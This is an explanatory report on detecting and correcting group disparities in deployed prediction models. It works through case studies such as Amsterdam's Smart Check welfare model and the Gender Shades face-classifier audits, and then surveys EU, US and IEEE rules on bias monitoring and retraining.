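According to the paper's discussion, updating reduced some of the widening in the disparity for pneumonia, but the paper's statistical test, which is more reliable, showed no effect.

These gaps are easy to misread because all three models were more accurate for women in 2013. Complications are rare, so accuracy here depends mostly on avoiding false alarms. Women had fewer complications, so fewer of them probably crossed the cut-off used for everyone. But flagging fewer women can also mean missing more of those who need care. In the 2013 test data, the readmission model caught roughly 70% of the men who would return to hospital and 56% of the women. A hospital that used the flags to arrange follow-up care should worry more about the missed women than about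 extra false alarms among men.

The updates to the readmission model restored its overall accuracy, but the share of readmissions it caught fell below the 2013 level. Readmissions had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases, so the old scores had probably become too high, and lowering them removed correct warnings along with false alarms.

Men account for about nine in ten cases, so a correction fitted to everyone mostly reflects the model's error for men. Suppose a model overstates men's risk by 2 percentage points and estimates women's risk correctly. The average error is 1.8 points, and subtracting that from every score leaves men's risk overstated by 0.2 points and women's understated by 1.8.

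The effect was milder for pneumonia. In the original model, the match between predicted and actual risk got worse for men and stayed steady for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating then improved the match more for men than for women, so in later years the gap was larger than it would have been without updating. By this measure the original model looks fairer, although few patients would choose it over the updated one.

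The results by race were also mixed. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, opening a gap between them. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model got worse overall, while its racial gap stayed about the same with or without updates. None of the models used race as an input.

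The study is good evidence that maintaining a model based on its overall performance can't be relied on to protect a particular group. It is much weaker evidence about retraining, because the models were only recalibrated and did not learn new patterns from later data. The study was also retrospective, and no surgeon saw the scores, so the predictions could not affect what happened to patients. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

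### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further and changed what its model learned, to address a particular disparity. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over caseworkers' job of deciding which welfare applications to send to investigators. More than half of the investigations that caseworkers requested found no wrongdoing, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

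The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

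Age was missing partly because welfare clients had objected to it. In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud. It also objected to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

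The city removed age and some other variables and carried on with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, told reporters that the council would probably never have supported the project. He may be right, but that is a reason to take the council's advice seriously. The council mainly objected to using such a model on welfare clients at all, and removing variables doesn't address that objection. Elected city councillors had even less influence, since they heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

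### The first model and its correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured its caseworkers and found that their mistakes, unlike the model's, fell more on women and Dutch nationals.

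The percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model can be turned back into counts.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

The city had chosen to equalise the false positive share, so it compared 137 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants per 1,000 with 177 non-Dutch ones. Suppose it closed this gap by dropping 80 flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, half of them wrong. It would then wrongly flag 137 people per 1,000 in each group, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have a 34% risk of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch one. Among the people flagged, 30% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch would be blameless, and the gap between those shares would grow from 6 points to 9. Lighthouse Reports found that this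 gap did grow substantially in the real model after the correction, as expected given the conflict between fairness measures.

The city's actual method was reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. In the standard version, each record gets this weight:

weight = expected number of such records ÷ actual number

The expected number is how many applicants in a group would have a given label if group and label were unrelated. The table has 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 470 Dutch and 597 non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, so the expected number for each group is 533.5.

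| Weight of each record | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as worth investigating | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Labelled as not worth investigating | 0.88 | 1.16 |

The weighted records contain no overall link between nationality and suspicion, so a model trained on them should be less likely to treat a feature as a warning sign just because it is common among foreign applicants. Amsterdam applied this weighting to Western and non-Western nationalities.

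In tests, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also examined parenthood, which the city had not. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap had grown after the correction.

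Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that equal treatment of migrants overall doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. An organisation can search for such combinations, but each correction may shift errors to a group it hasn't yet checked.

### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on live applications, almost 1,600 of them. The city and Lighthouse Reports describe the results differently.

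| | The city | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the pilot | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Wrongful flags | fewer than under the old method | mostly more investigations, with about the same success rate |
| Bias | analysis inconclusive | women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch |

Even the city's own sources give different dates. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, lists April to July.

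The disagreement about wrongful flags is harder to explain. If 100 investigations become 130 and half still find nothing, the number of people investigated without cause rises from 50 to 65. The city may have counted something else, such as errors at a later stage of review. Neither side had a good comparison, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests behind Lighthouse's figures. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

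Both accounts could be correct about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80) and 12.2% of the women (98), a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, the same 22% gap would be just about statistically significant. So the pilot gave the city good reason to worry that the model disadvantaged women, but didn't prove that it did.

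The city could have waited for more data. At the lower rates, the sample size formula used earlier for error rates requires about 3,200 women and 3,200 men. At the pilot's pace, collecting that many would take about 12 months based on Lighthouse Reports' dates, or 20 based on the city's. De Koning asked for about 12 more months. Collecting enough data on migrant women would have taken longer.

It is also unclear why the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants reversed. More than half of the training cases had been labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was therefore too low, so the model flagged too many people. But a low cut-off doesn't explain why the extra errors fell on Dutch applicants. The model may have been overcorrected. If the link between nationality and suspicion came partly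 from how officials had chosen past cases, it may have been weaker among ordinary applicants, and weights designed to cancel the old link would then push the model too far the other way. With so few applications, chance may also have contributed.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that turned out to be heavily biased. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024, which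 doesn't fit the city's chronology.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The decision was politically understandable in a country where an earlier algorithm had contributed to accusations of benefit fraud against tens of thousands of families. It was also reasonable on the evidence, since the model had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers and people could be harmed while the city gathered more data.

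But stopping the pilot did not remove the disparity either. Applications went back to caseworkers, and the city had found that their mistakes fell more on women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. Her group's advice would have been more useful if the city had applied it to the existing system as well as the model.

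### Face classifiers after Gender Shades

The best-known success of retraining began with a test in May 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial services that label a face as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three Nordic countries so that darker-skinned women would make up a substantial part of the test. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reports that the services mislabeled 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while Microsoft's and IBM's made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

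The researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ in December 2017, and published them with the companies' names two months later. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Errors on darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
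|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Accuracy improved for darker-skinned women without falling for any other group. Overall error rates also fell, for instance from 6.2% to about 0.5% at Microsoft, and results for lighter-skinned men were as good as before. Several companies stressed the importance of broader training data, and new recordings have helped speech recognisers understand people with Parkinson's disease. But outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' improvement came from new photographs and how much from other changes to the software.

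Raji and Buolamwini attribute the improvement to publicly naming several competitors at once. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos only weakly supports this, because nobody had measured those two companies in 2017, and they may also have been improving from an even worse start.

The case also shows why a company's own re-test isn't enough. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. But IBM counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence. This excluded the faces that were hardest to classify, so a customer who needs an answer for every photograph would see the higher rate.

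Later tests suggest that the improvement was real but incomplete. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) retested Microsoft's and Amazon's services on the photographs of politicians and on a much larger set of police photographs.

| Error rate in 2021 | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, darker-skinned women | 4.1% | 3.3% |
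| Politicians, lighter-skinned men | 0% | 0.3% |
| Police photographs, African-American women | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| Police photographs, white men | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Amazon's error rate on the politicians had dropped by about nine tenths since 2018, although the first audit had not targeted the company. The rate was twice as high on the police photographs. Qiu and colleagues point out that companies may by then have used the politicians' photographs in training, which would make their systems look more accurate on the older test than they really are. Differences between the two sets of photographs could also explain part of the gap. But errors were still more than ten times as frequent on African-American women as on white men.

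Freely available classifiers can be far worse, and in ways the original audit didn't look for. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them on artificial faces from an image generator. One, DeepFace, recognised 68.7% of "happy" women as women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones, and was right about men at least 98.5% of the time. Artificial faces may exaggerate the problem, since the generator could have drawn unhappy women with more masculine features. But a developer who checked only skin colour and gender would not discover how much expression mattered.

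Accuracy at predicting gender is also weak evidence of accuracy at matching one face with another, which is what police software does. Qiu and colleagues found that photographs with the wrong gender label produced fewer false matches in some comparisons and more missed matches in others. Microsoft eventually withdrew gender prediction from its face analysis service, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. It stopped offering the feature to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to stop using it.

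### What separates the cases

Better data could plausibly fix the fault in the face classifiers, and the researchers could reliably check whether it had. They knew the gender of the politicians in the photographs without relying on the companies' earlier decisions. Amsterdam's labels, by contrast, were caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. Reweighting changed how much each judgement counted but did not correct the wrong ones. The city needed a random sample of applications that several people had checked independently, including applications that nobody found suspicious.

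The results also depended on which group the change targeted. The face-analysis companies responded to a published error rate for darker-skinned women, and error rates fell most for that group. In the veterans' study, the update rule did not refer to women or Black patients, so any benefit to them was a side effect. Amsterdam targeted only one gap, and the disparity for parents grew. A rule avoids both problems if it targets the worst-served group and blocks any update that harms another group, like the constraints on alternatives in the Upstart case.

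The face classifiers passed a second test on the same photographs. Smart Check also passed its second test, on old applications, and its problems appeared only when the city used it on new ones. If Amsterdam had stopped measuring before then, reweighting would probably be cited as a success. Nobody tracked the face classifiers as carefully in the products that used them, so their success is less certain than it looks from the test results, and these cases don't show that companies fix bias better than cities do.

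A cheaper precaution than a live pilot is to run the new version on incoming applications without acting on its results. Staff decide as before until there are enough cases in each group to detect a gap that matters. Experts would need to check a random sample of the cases, including ones the model didn't flag. This takes staff time and delays the benefits of a good update, but no applicant faces an investigation because of an untested correction.

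Sometimes a model performs worse because it is being used on different people. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients for each one truly at risk. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, after the hospital had started using the model on a much broader range of patients. Among the original kind of patient, it was still only 22. Retraining on everyone might have helped the newly included patients, but the hospital first had to decide whether screening them was worthwhile.

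A hospital that buys its model may not be able to retrain it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that licences can forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain, and that vendors often document their training methods too poorly for anyone else to do either well. In that case, the hospital can tell the vendor what it found, warn its doctors, or switch the model off until a new version arrives. There was no agreed guidance on when a widening gap between groups justifies a pause, so a buyer should make sure the contract specifies this and gives it the right to test each new version on its own patients before that version goes live.

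## What do laws and standards require?

Buyers have to negotiate these rights because the law rarely provides them. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards on AI bias specifies how large a gap between groups must be before an organisation has to pause or retrain a system. The EU has the most detailed monitoring duties, but most of them don't apply yet. In the United States, federal and state governments dropped several requirements in 2026, although the medical regulator now approves some retraining in advance.

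### When the EU's duties begin

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, policing, credit and welfare, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

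| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks, in its wider form | 27 July 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Rules for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The articles on monitoring and incident reporting were not postponed, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The most natural reading is that nobody has to comply before December 2027.

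A private company's system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company releases a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the Act may never require the company to monitor it. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to fix a disparity if the fix would count as a significant change. The amending law doesn't define "significant", so a company can't be sure whether retraining would end its exemption.

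### The EU's duty to monitor

Providers have the main duty. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. They must follow a written plan, and their monitoring must be proportionate to the risks.

The article doesn't mention groups, but the technical requirements require providers to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore struggle to show that its system still complied. The provider does, however, choose which groups to compare, which measure to use and how often to check.

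The original Act called for a binding template for monitoring plans. The omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems need a plan. Providers depend on deployers, such as banks and employers, who usually hold the data on outcomes. The monitoring duty excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a company that sells them face-matching software might learn little about its errors in use.

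Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that keep learning after release. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group and can amplify that bias by learning from its own results.

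This rule may not cover every system that has the problem. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes systems that continue to learn as adapting automatically. A lender whose staff retrain its model every quarter may fall outside that description, even though its records also lack the outcomes of refused applicants. The model's provider would still have the general duty to look for bias in the data.

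### Hiring and lending in the United States

No general US federal law requires organisations to monitor AI for bias, so the rules vary by place and industry. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require employers to stop using the tool, however bad the results are.

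Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. The sample is too small to estimate compliance across the city, and nobody has established that all 17 were violations. Still, employers that ignored the law evidently ran little risk. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

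Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Employers therefore have a legal reason to look for disparities, but have to work out for themselves how to do so.

Colorado came closest to a general duty, with a 2024 law that never took effect. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of high-risk systems. They would also have had to tell the attorney general about known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court stayed enforcement in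 April 2026, and that the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were challenging the law's constitutionality.

On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the annual impact assessments. Companies must still disclose information and keep records about systems used in important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Those records could help an investigator reconstruct a disparity later, but companies would still need to monitor their systems to find disparities themselves.

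Federal lending rules used to give lenders a strong reason to check for bias. Under the "effects test", a policy that formally treated everyone alike could still be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group and the lender could reasonably have met its business need in a less harmful way. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to the test since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critique by the consumer-law group NCLC. The critique links the test's removal to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

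The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them against it. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach disadvantaged groups.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and lenders can still measure disparities. But a lender that finds a disparity now faces less risk of action by the CFPB if it does nothing, and has less reason to search for a less discriminatory alternative. Some legal risk remains, because Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

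### Permission to collect group data

EU data protection law generally restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and other sensitive characteristics. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other systems. A bank that rents its credit model can now rely on the permission too.

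The organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
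- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

Two of these conditions complicate monitoring. If a lender deletes its labels after fixing one disparity, it can't recheck the same records when complaints reveal a problem for a narrower group. It can keep group totals, but only for the groups it had already considered. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out arrangements like Airbnb's, in which an outside partner assigns the race labels. A bank could instead calculate the error rates itself and send its vendor only the totals.

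According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026, when the omnibus was still a proposal, that sensitive data be used for bias checks only where strictly necessary, and the final text includes that condition.

For deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a "does not create any obligation" to check for bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that this leaves the decision to the organisation. The permission is still useful because it removes a common excuse for not checking. Most US lenders, by contrast, can't require applicants to state their race.

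### The duty to report

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to a national regulator. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists what counts, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Bias would usually fall under the last of these. Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example.

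Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a "widespread infringement", which could include a biased model that breaks the law in several countries. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A lender should therefore contact the regulator and save a copy of the faulty model before testing a fix.

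The regulator must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the omnibus, those bodies can get the documents they need through the regulator, including records that the regulator has to request from the company. This could give outsiders the kind of evidence that advocates for women veterans lacked.

A disparity is not automatically a breach of the law, so a provider may not have to report it. The reporting deadline runs from the moment the company becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never compares groups may never have anything to report. The Act set a deadline of August 2025 for the Commission's guidance. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 but had not issued a final version by the time of the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, written after the omnibus came out in July 2026.

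### Re-assessment after a change

Before a high-risk system goes on sale in the EU, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For hiring, credit and welfare systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the check is documented but not necessarily independent.

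A modification can be substantial if it may affect compliance or if it changes the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a retailer that retrains its hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications. The update might slightly change how well the tool works for different groups, and it is unclear whether this calls for a new assessment. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist raises the same question, even though it changes no code or training data.

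CERRE points out that providers can influence whether an update counts as substantial by choosing how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could make good use of this by stating in advance how far each group's error rate may move and treating any update outside that range as substantial. But it could also describe its planned changes so vaguely that almost no update would count as substantial.

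In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital model estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first model's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives different scores from the ones it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. If a rule requires each update to be assessed separately, this effect can be missed. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions between systems where relevant, but they would need to know which other systems the hospital uses.

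The US has a more developed procedure for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell an AI-enabled device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new application.

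For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it every year on recent patients and release a new version only if it catches at least 80% of cases in every listed group. If a version caught 88% of cases in men and 74% in women, the manufacturer would have to keep the old one or try retraining again. The FDA would have seen this limit before anyone knew the results, so the manufacturer couldn't switch afterwards to a measure that made the model look better. However, the plan can protect only the groups it lists. If hospitals later find that the model fails patients with a rare blood disorder, a new version could pass every check in the plan and still make those patients' care worse.

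### The IEEE's voluntary standard

IEEE 7003-2024 is a voluntary standard that the IEEE, an international engineering association, published in January 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It is free to download. It covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to define the uses a system is suitable for, and how to keep users from misreading the system's outputs.

The IEEE standard's central tool is the bias profile, a record of bias-related decisions and findings that an organisation keeps throughout a system's life. The organisation identifies the people who use the system or are affected by it, considers how bias could harm them, and continues to evaluate the system after release. The IEEE working group distinguishes harmful bias from "productive" bias, meaning differences in treatment that serve the system's purpose. For example, a medical model should give older patients a higher risk score if they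 are at higher risk.

A lender with such a profile could look up why it chose to compare false positive rates, which groups it consulted and what happened after the last alarm. This would help when staff leave or a regulator asks questions. But the standard sets no numerical threshold, so a lender could follow the process carefully and still accept a large disparity.

### What the rules leave open

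| | Which groups | How often | Gap that compels action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | provider chooses | throughout the system's life, at intervals the provider chooses | none |
| FDA change control plan | manufacturer proposes | at each planned change | any limits in the agreed plan |
| New York City | sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | once a year | none |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | no duty to compare groups | – | none |
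| IEEE 7003-2024 | organisation identifies them | throughout the system's life | none |

New York's rule is the most specific about groups and timing, but it doesn't cover disability or age, and a provider can still replace a model the day after the audit. The EU's duty is better suited to systems that change, but a provider could comply with its wording by doing a little work or a lot. Upstart's voluntary 0.90 trigger was more precise than any of these rules.

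Fairness measures conflict, and a gap that is tolerable in film recommendations would be unacceptable in decisions about detention. These are good reasons for the law to set different limits for different settings instead of one number, but they don't justify having no limits. Participants in the workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 complained about missing thresholds, so some organisations would probably welcome limits.

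A workable compromise would be to require each organisation to publish its groups, schedule and limit before launch. A regulator could then check whether the organisation had followed its own plan, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is fair. Companies would be tempted to set lax limits, but customers and advocates could compare limits across lenders.

### The cost objection

Companies object that these duties are expensive. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, critics of Colorado's first law expected significant costs, and many people in the technology industry feared that companies would avoid the state. The EU also cited costs as a reason for its delay. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and according to the omnibus, keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly. This is a fair argument for some delay, because companies can't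 follow unfinished standards.

The counterargument is that delay also harms other people, such as loan applicants. Suppose 500 reliable applicants from one group apply to a lender each week, and its model starts to wrongly refuse 15% of them instead of 10%. That is 25 extra wrongful refusals a week, or about 1,700 over the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules for credit. Discrimination law still applies in the meantime, but most of these applicants would have no way of knowing they had a case.

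Calculating error rates for each group costs little once a lender has the labels and outcomes. Most of the money goes to getting reliable labels, having experts review cases and writing documentation. The EU has tried to reduce the paperwork by letting small companies use simpler forms and banks add AI monitoring to the systems they already run. This is a better way to save money than exempting older models, which are just as likely to drift as new ones.

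The objection is strongest for small organisations. By the earlier sample size formula, a lender with 300 reliable applicants a year in a group would need more than four years to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. Such a lender would do better to read a sample of refusals and leave the statistics to the model's provider, which can combine group totals from all the lenders that use the model.
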